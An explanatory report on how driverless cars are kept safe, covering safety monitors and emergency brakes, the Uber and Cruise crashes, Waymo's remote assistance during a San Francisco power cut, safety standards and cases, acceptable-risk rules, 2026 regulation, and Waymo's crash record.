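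Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks the road ten times a second, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to act, so the car may travel a further 8 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor must take over when a stationary obstacle is 48 metres away. Beyond that distance, the planner can produce any plan at this speed, even one that leads straight into the obstacle, because the car's safety depends only on the monitor and the brakes, as long as the monitor locates the obstacle correctly.

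For some machines, the monitor can easily get the information it needs. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can detect when the drone is about to leave and turn it back. Neither system needs machine learning, so engineers can trust the drone as a whole without trusting the AI that flies it.

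A car's monitor has to know about pedestrians, and the best way to detect pedestrians is to use a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as the main difficulty with guarding a self-driving car. They compare several arrangements, which differ mainly in how the guard gets its picture of the road:

| The guard's picture of the road | What the guard can do | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same map that the planner uses | Reject unsafe paths between the objects on the map | It can't protect a person who is missing from the map |
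| A separate map from different learned software | Catch some of the objects that the first system misses | Nobody can show that the two systems fail independently |
| Simple sensing without machine learning, such as radar linked to emergency braking | Stop the car for a large object straight ahead, in a way engineers can verify | It brakes late and hard, raises false alarms and misses other dangers |

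Checking a path with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, for example, usually relies on the planner's own map. Emergency braking does not depend on that map, but it is crude. In American Automobile Association tests, the systems in ordinary cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against cars coming from the side at junctions. Braking for a false alarm is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not stop in time.

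Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining the arrangements, as nuclear power stations do. A reactor has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that steps in when conditions drift towards danger, and a simple shutdown system, which engineers verify most thoroughly. The limitation system can't guarantee safety, but it makes emergency shutdowns rare, which avoids disruption and expense. Similarly, a car's planner might mistake a solid object for an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A learned safety layer that treats every object as solid could change lanes early enough that the emergency brake would rarely be needed.

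Engineers can test an emergency brake in far fewer trials than the whole car would need, but the trials have to resemble the situations in which the other layers fail. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the learned layer catches nine out of ten. The brake then has to act once in 100,000 hours, and if it works 99 times out of 100, a mistake gets past all three layers once in ten million hours. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure are enough to show that the brake is 99% reliable, whereas testing the whole car would take 30 million hours of driving. But the situations in which the other two layers fail are likely to involve darkness, bad weather or odd shapes, so a brake that stops for 300 dummies in daylight may do much worse in those conditions.

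Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest fitting several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, which they call a micro-ODD. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a guard for motorways would sense further ahead and slow the car earlier. The car would need a reliable way to tell which conditions it was in. They think this task might be simple enough to do without machine learning, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

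The Volvo in Tempe left the factory with a guard of this type. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and found that its emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had turned the system off because its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and might have interfered with them, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise commands from two computers. These were real problems, but Uber did not replace everything the guard did. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

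A guard is also useless if the computer that runs it loses power. Robotaxis therefore commonly carry a second computer, with its own power supply, that can steer and stop the car. This protects against broken hardware, but if both computers run the same software, they will make the same mistakes. Two different programs can at least reveal an error by disagreeing. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area, and turned the lights red when the results differed. Neither design needed a way to tell which program was wrong, because it had a safe response to any disagreement.

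### Stopping, and then moving again

When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a safe stop. This is the nearest equivalent to a red signal, but it is less dependable. Koopman points out that the name overstates how safe this state is, since it only has to be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops and what is around it.

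After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on the type of collision, its severity and who was involved. Pulling over is often sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

In the San Francisco crash, the robotaxi's front wheel ran over the pedestrian, and the car stopped with her underneath 1.78 seconds after hitting her. The software had classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but an error in its position estimate kept it from detecting this.

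Her body was resisting the car's movement, which made a wheel slip. The software treated the slip as a fault in the vehicle and stopped the car again. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them.

The investigators found no failure of hardware or software in the ordinary sense. The manoeuvre meant to reduce the danger relied on the same mistaken model of the car's surroundings. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 cars. If each had driven 30,000 miles a year, the fleet would have had one such collision every four months to three and a half years.

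Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. Koopman wants a broader rule. If a car may have hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate them, it should not move until a person has checked. Waiting does little harm on a quiet street, but on a fast road it could expose passengers to a second collision, so the car would still need some way to judge which danger was greater.

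Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona who could have checked, but the car did not wait for them. It began pulling over less than two seconds after the impact. The assistants connected within five seconds, which was too late to prevent the movement, and saw that it was already under way.

### The person in the driving seat

Companies that test unfinished software usually rely on a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Uber explicitly gave its driver this role. It intended the one-second delay in emergency braking partly to give the driver time to act, but the software did not sound an alarm when the delay began and did so only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

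Drivers need far longer than that. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that people needed just under three seconds on average to take back control of an automated car, and some needed much longer. A driver who watches the road can react sooner than one who waits for an alarm. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to brake or steer, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

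The driver was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and looked up about one second before the impact.

The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and also criticised Uber for relying on her in this way. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Five months earlier Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars, and supervisors rarely looked at the videos of the drivers. Few people can watch a machine attentively for hours when they almost never have to intervene. Psychologists call the resulting loss of attention automation complacency, and have found it among pilots, air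 traffic controllers and ships' crews.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how often people notice an automatic system's failures in a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites. Volunteers performed two tasks from a simulated flight while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for them. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

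Better software can therefore make the human driver a worse backup. Suppose a company cuts its software's dangerous mistakes from 100 a year to 10, but its drivers, who now have little to do, catch a third of the mistakes instead of four-fifths. The number that nobody catches falls from 20 a year to about 7, which is a threefold improvement rather than a tenfold one.

People who do pay attention may also trust the machine too much, which is called automation bias. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, a computer aid sometimes failed to point out an event that was visible on the instruments. Volunteers with the aid missed about 40% of these events, compared with about 3% for volunteers without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, people followed it roughly two-thirds of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted it. The volunteers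 were students in a laboratory, and trained staff may do better, but the result matters for anyone whose job is to approve a car's planned actions.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures deal with inattention, but they can't give a driver more time when the software recognises a danger only at the last moment.

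### Seventy assistants and a city without power

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so its human backup is a remote assistant in an office, who usually doesn't steer. The car slows or stops, sends the assistant a question with its camera images, and waits for an answer. One assistant can serve many cars because most cars need no help most of the time. This works only if the cars don't all need help at once for the same reason, just as the calculation for two sensors holds only if they don't fail for the same reason.

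On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask an assistant to confirm that it can go, a precaution from the company's early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer.

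Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had few problems during the first five hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests surged, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that appeared to need outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number of cars waiting at dark signals.

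The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A rough calculation shows how they could be overwhelmed. Suppose each request takes half a minute, so 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, about 13 arrive per minute and no car has to wait. But if each car reaches a dark junction after every two minutes of driving and requests help each time, the assistants can serve it only once every 5.7 minutes, and it stands still for about 3.7 of those minutes. The stopped cars block others, including other robotaxis. Stanford CIS notes that someone may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each assistant deals with one car at a time.

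The power cut weakened other safeguards too. It disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and cars need those networks to reach an assistant. Waymo's depots lost power. The city's emergency department made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

A stopped car seldom injures anyone by itself, so engineers choose stopping as the fallback. But SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. A hazard analysis of one car at one dark junction would probably have found that waiting for confirmation was safest.

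Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a whole district as having no power, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue of requests during the next power cut. But more cars will cross dark junctions without a person checking first, so safety there will depend more on the software's decisions.

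## How is it decided that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Even if every safeguard works as planned, a driverless car will sometimes hurt someone. Engineers call the risk that remains the residual risk. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation on safety principles, calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions. Someone therefore has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and the car's makers have to argue from evidence that their car stays below that limit.

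### Four standards

The car industry's main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error that releases the brakes. Engineers rate each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver or someone else could prevent the harm. The ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Level D requires that random hardware faults cause the dangerous event less than once in 100 million hours. When power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can usually still turn the wheel with more effort. Nobody can do that in a driverless car, so the same fault may receive a stricter level.

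In the Tempe crash, the software hit a pedestrian without any malfunction of this kind. ISO 21448, which followed in 2022, covers harm that comes from the limits of a design, such as a camera that low sun can dazzle, or from an incomplete specification. It divides the situations a car may meet into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian uses a crossing in daylight, and the car stops | Area 2: low sun hides a pedestrian from the cameras |
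| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has thought of the situation, but the car copes | Area 3: nobody has thought of the situation, and the car does something dangerous |

Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the design or by restricting where the car may drive. They shrink area 3 by searching for new dangers in simulations and on roads. Each danger they find moves to area 2, where they can work on it. Nobody can show that area 3 is empty, so the company sets a limit for the remaining risk and collects evidence that the car meets it.

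UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, addresses how to combine all this evidence. Koopman led the drafting of the first edition, published in 2020. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It lists topics that the safety case must cover, including many known pitfalls, and a company that leaves one out has to explain why it doesn't apply. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a design.

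The newest of the four, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), concerns AI in road vehicles. It covers how to set safety requirements for a learned component, choose and check its training data, and monitor the component in use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had complained in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing standards offered only high-level principles and left the methods open to interpretation. ISO/PAS 8800 gives more detailed guidance, but companies still have to decide how often a pedestrian detector may be wrong.

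### One claim and its weakest assumption

A safety case for a robotaxi contains a great many claims. Suppose one of them is that, at up to 25 mph, the car stops for at least 999 out of 1,000 pedestrians who step into its path 20 metres ahead. The company supports it with three narrower claims:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects the pedestrian immediately | 3,000 staged crossings without a miss | The test pedestrians resemble those in the city |
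| The car begins to brake within half a second | Timing records from the car's computer | The records include the computer's busiest moments |
| The brakes slow the car by 7 m/s² | Measurements on a test track | The road is dry |

At 25 mph the car travels 5.6 metres before it begins to brake and another 8.9 metres while braking. It stops after 14.5 metres, with 5.5 metres to spare.

An assessor can easily test the last assumption. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 21.2 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. The company can repair the argument by limiting the car to 20 mph in the rain, which brings the stopping distance back to about 14.5 metres.

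The assumption about the test pedestrians is weaker, because nobody can check it on a track. By the rule of three, 3,000 crossings without a miss support a detection rate of 99.9%, but only for similar pedestrians. The testers might all have been adults who walked upright, while one in 50 of the city's pedestrians is a child who runs into the road. If the network misses one in 20 of those children, they alone account for one miss per 1,000 pedestrians, which is the entire 0.1% miss rate allowed. The staged crossings could not have revealed this, because they included no children.

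The company could compare its testers with recordings of the city's pedestrians and add child-sized dummies. After release, it could count how often the network first detects a pedestrian at less than 20 metres even though the person was in view earlier. UL 4600 calls such a measure a safety performance indicator. If the count is too high, part of the argument is false, and the company can learn this before anyone is hurt.

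### Confirmation bias

Leveson objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will mostly look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, probably because leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board were killed. The Nimrod's safety case had been finished only shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found it full of errors. The people who prepared it had generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

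Leveson's remedy is to have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave suggested calling the safety case a "risk case", to remind people to look for risks. Bloomfield and Rushby want the writers to search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. In the example above, "all the testers were adults" is a defeater. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, though an assessor paid by the company may be reluctant to disappoint it. These remedies are sensible, but researchers have little evidence on how many accidents they prevent.

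### Safer than whom?

A safety case can only show that a car meets a limit that someone has already chosen. Regulators and engineers mainly discuss four rules for choosing it:

| Rule | A car is acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | It does less harm per mile than human drivers as a whole |
| Careful and competent driver | It is at least as safe as a driver who is skilled, sober and attentive |
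| Positive risk balance | Its introduction prevents more harm than it causes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it is worth |

The average driver is a lower standard than it may seem, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and that impaired and distracted drivers cause half of these while driving a tenth of the miles. The other drivers cause 50 crashes in 90 million miles, or about 56 per 100 million. A driverless car that causes 80 per 100 million miles is 20% safer than the average driver but about 44% more dangerous than a careful one, so it meets a standard based on the average driver but not one based on careful drivers.

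Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the positive risk balance in 2017. This rule and the first one can lead to different decisions, although engineers often treat them as the same. If robotaxis replace all human drivers and have 10% fewer injuries per mile, but attract so many train passengers that total road mileage rises by 20%, road injuries increase by 8%.

The last rule, from British workplace law, lets a company leave out a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose fitting a thermal camera to a whole fleet would cost £10 million and prevent two deaths, and officials value each prevented death at £2 million. The camera would cost 2.5 times as much as the benefit, and people can disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate. Unlike the other rules, this one can require a company to keep improving a car that is already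 safer than any human driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of these ideas. The government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. When an earlier government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought the standard was too low because machines never get tired. The Department for Transport replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that demanding one would delay the benefits.

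The department also decided against a numerical target. Small trials can't provide enough data to show that a car has met one, British crash records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road. Assessors will instead look for behaviour such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach to automated lane keeping, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The British plan is based on the plausible assumption that cars which behave carefully in tests will crash no more often than careful people, but only experience on the road can confirm it.

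### Release early or wait?

A strict rule can also lead to more deaths, because people keep driving while driverless cars improve. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared releasing driverless cars in the United States when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled many possible futures, varying how quickly the cars spread and improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them within about 15 years and in all of them over the longer term. In some futures, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

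Simple arithmetic explains much of this result. Suppose that 40,000 people die on the roads each year and that cars which are 10% safer take over a tenth of the driving. These cars would prevent 400 deaths a year, so delaying them by ten years would lead to 4,000 more deaths. If experience on the road also helps engineers improve the cars faster, the delay would lead to even more.

The argument depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. Showing this from deaths alone would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula, so a regulator who believed it before release would be relying on other evidence. A car that seemed 10% safer might be 10% more dangerous. Early crashes could also turn the public against the technology and delay it for years.

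Koopman objects to relying on an average at all. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape blame by pointing to 20 years of safe driving. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that safety must also exclude negligent driving and unfair transfers of risk. For example, human drivers in a city might kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, while driverless cars would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but twice as many pedestrians would die, including many who never chose to ride in such a car.

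Defenders of early release can answer that people also die because of a delay, although nobody can identify those an earlier release would have saved. In the example, 30 more people die if the city keeps its human drivers. But the choice is seldom between these cars and none. A regulator who refuses them can expect the company to work on pedestrian detection, which it would have less reason to do if the regulator judged the cars by their average safety. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the company could fix a specific problem fairly quickly, and weakest when the only objection is that the cars aren't yet nearly perfect.

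Under Britain's draft principles, makers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which is part of Koopman's position. Such an increase is easier to detect for pedestrians than for wheelchair users, whose road deaths are so rare that a doubled risk could go unnoticed for years.

### What the public wants

People generally demand much more safety from driverless cars than from human drivers. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged self-driving cars and others judged cars with human drivers. The researchers compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be tolerable. Half of the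 respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of the current traffic risk.

A car that is four times as safe causes 75% fewer deaths, so this demand is close to one of the strict policies that Kalra and Groves found would lead to many more deaths. In 2021, after three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan suggested that people make such demands because most of them think they drive better than average. A car that is merely safer than the average driver therefore seems to them worse than their own driving. They also tend to distrust decisions by algorithms.

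Few respondents to surveys like these have experienced the risks they are asked about, and the wording can affect their answers. In workshops for the Department for Transport, people were more willing to accept the "careful and competent" standard once they understood it was higher than the average driver's. Opinions may also change as more people ride in the cars. A regulator doesn't have to adopt the public's figure, but a company that ignores it may find that few people will use its cars or tolerate its first serious crash.

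### After release

Some assumptions behind an approval can be tested only in use, so regulators limit early deployments and monitor them. California, for example, issues permits for autonomous vehicles in stages. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a manufacturer to test a car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to offer a commercial service. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the car crashes at most once in about 17,000 miles, while human drivers have a reported crash about once in half a million. The test mileage can therefore reveal an obviously unsafe car, but the safety case has to provide most of the assurance.

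If problems appear later, the California DMV can limit how many cars a company runs, where and how fast they drive, or in what weather. This lets the DMV respond to trouble in fog, for example, without shutting down the whole service. Police can also send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is on or within 30 seconds of its use. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates or a vehicle needs towing. It reports many less serious crashes monthly.

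Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes to NHTSA. The agency extended the deadline because its staff often didn't follow up for several days, and because companies usually contacted it directly after a notable crash. The same change reduced the reporting required for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the agency for no longer requiring a report when a car with one of these systems merely needs towing.

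NHTSA staff look for patterns in the reports, such as several cars making the same mistake. They can then open a defect investigation, ask the company for records and order a recall. American law defines a safety defect as one that creates an unreasonable risk, so investigators don't have to find a broken part. Companies often recall their cars before the agency orders them to, as Waymo did in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

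A software recall usually means installing a new version, often over a wireless connection. One update can correct a mistake in thousands of cars, whereas a lesson learned by a human driver helps only that driver. But an update can also introduce a new mistake in all of those cars at once, so the company has to revise the safety case for each one.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has no federal approval process for the driving ability of automated cars. Companies certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights, and they need an exemption for a vehicle that doesn't comply. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained one in 2026. According to Techdirt, NHTSA was investigating Tesla in September for putting its Cybercab into service in Austin without going through the exemption process. The agency is also rewriting the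 equipment rules, and has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reported that the agency proposed new lighting rules for automated vehicles in October.

NHTSA also plans tests of how the cars drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants them to be objective, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends. Such tests would be fair and predictable, but a fixed list of tests can't include situations that nobody has thought of.

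The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that a House panel advanced in February 2026, would instead require a safety case. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this fits awkwardly with existing law, which requires objective federal vehicle standards. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft didn't require companies to submit their safety cases to the government routinely, so a weak argument could go unread until after a crash. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it was still unclear in June whether Congress would agree on any general law for automated vehicles. Meanwhile, the states decide whether and how companies may operate, and California's rules are among the most detailed.

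In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of automated vehicle before anyone can sell it. The regulation requires the vehicle to be "free of unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, taking account of crash data and the performance of careful drivers. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council argued that the criteria should set a higher level of safety than exists on today's roads, because the EU wants to halve road deaths and serious injuries by 2030.

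The EU's rules also require a car that has crashed to try to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. It may resume normal driving only after its self-checks or a human operator confirm that it is safe. These rules might not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because Cruise's car was performing the kind of manoeuvre they require, and its checks had not detected the woman underneath.

Companies may register at most 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or objects in their path. Lawmakers can demand nearly foolproof behaviour in a car park because a slow car can stop within a few metres. On ordinary roads, the regulation requires only that cars avoid "reasonably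 foreseeable" collisions.

Britain's system is not yet complete. In June 2026 the government published ten draft safety principles and consulted on them until 9 September. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, noted that the government had listed no vehicles as automated under the previous 2018 law. Once the new system is running, officials will authorise vehicles, monitor them and publish an annual report on their performance.

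A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Britain expects the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale to take effect in early 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the other version, which the United States helped to draft, takes effect in a country only once that country adopts it through its own procedures. Both versions rely more on safety cases and monitoring in use than on tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities will therefore need staff who can find the weakest assumption in a company's safety case.

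## What does the record of driverless cars show?

A safety case predicts how well a car will drive, and the miles it drives after release show whether the prediction was right. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The total had passed 100 million only in July 2025, according to NHTSA.

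Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and publishes the difference between that estimate and its own cars' crash count. The approximate counts below follow from those differences and the percentage reductions Waymo reports. For example, it reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 94.8%, so human drivers would have had about 58 (55/0.948) and Waymo's cars had about three.

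| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An inflated airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

One of the seven pedestrians was presumably a child in Santa Monica who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in January 2026. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

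Waymo's advantage is largest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 with injuries, compared with an expected 169. These made up almost half of their injury crashes. The company doesn't publish who was at fault. A car can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it, but braking for no reason makes such a crash more likely.

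### Estimating what human drivers would have done

Waymo's own counts come from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. To count serious-injury crashes, Waymo also requests the police reports and includes a crash if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If it can't get the report in time, it lists the crash as "unknown".

Waymo's researchers calculate the expected counts from state records of police-reported crashes and of total mileage in the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles, and they leave out freeways because the comparison covers only surface streets. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile. They also assume that 32% of crashes with any injury never reach the police records, and raise the human rate for those crashes to compensate.

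The researchers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each person crashed after 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has the same crash rate as each of them. If an analyst compared it with a human rate of one crash per 200 miles, it would look twice as dangerous.

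Waymo's researchers set out the method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, compared 56.7 million rider-only miles with human driving, one type of crash at a time. The figures for individual cities show how much depends on the human benchmark:

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
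|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Human drivers have almost three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, but Waymo's cars have fewer in San Francisco than in Los Angeles. San Francisco's streets may be difficult in ways that affect human drivers more than software. The city's police may also record minor injuries more thoroughly, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by location.

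If the lowest benchmark, the one for Phoenix, is applied to every mile, human drivers would have had about 529 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would be 65% fewer instead of 82%. Keeping each city's own benchmark but removing the correction for unreported crashes gives a reduction of 74%. The exact percentage is open to dispute, but Waymo had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had under any reasonable benchmark.

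### Three crashes instead of 58

Three is a small number, and with slightly different luck it could have been one or six. A count of three fits any long-run average between about 0.6 and 8.8, with 95% confidence. Dividing by the expected 58 gives

0.6/58 ≈ 1% and 8.8/58 ≈ 15%

so Waymo's cars have between 85% and 99% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark. If they were only as safe as the average driver, the chance of three or fewer would be less than one in a billion billion.

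A mistake in the benchmark could matter more than chance. At the Phoenix rate for serious crashes, human drivers would have had about 27 instead of 58. Waymo's three would still be 89% fewer, and even 8.8 would be about two-thirds fewer. The "unknown" cases could also raise Waymo's count, but if there were five and all proved serious, the reduction from 58 would still be 86%.

The counts also help show whether Waymo's cars are improving, which the company's disengagement reports couldn't establish. Over the first 71.1 million miles counted, Waymo recorded 34 crashes in which an airbag inflated, or 0.48 per million miles. Over the next 200 million miles, it recorded about 46, or 0.23 per million. With counts of this size, chance alone would rarely halve the rate. A different mix of streets or a change in how Waymo classifies crashes could explain part of the fall, but most of it is more likely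 due to better software.

### Deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's serious crashes include fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles.

If none of Waymo's three crashes was fatal, then by the rule of three we can say only that its death rate is probably no higher than that of human drivers. If each crash killed one person, its rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the human rate to three times that rate. The comparison is also rough because the American rate includes driving on freeways and country roads.

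Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths, and says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference. If its cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the company could probably demonstrate the improvement at about 580 million miles. That is about twice its present mileage, and it would get there in roughly two years at its recent pace. Over that distance, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average, with about a 5% chance of causing two or fewer. Waymo's cars would have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer.

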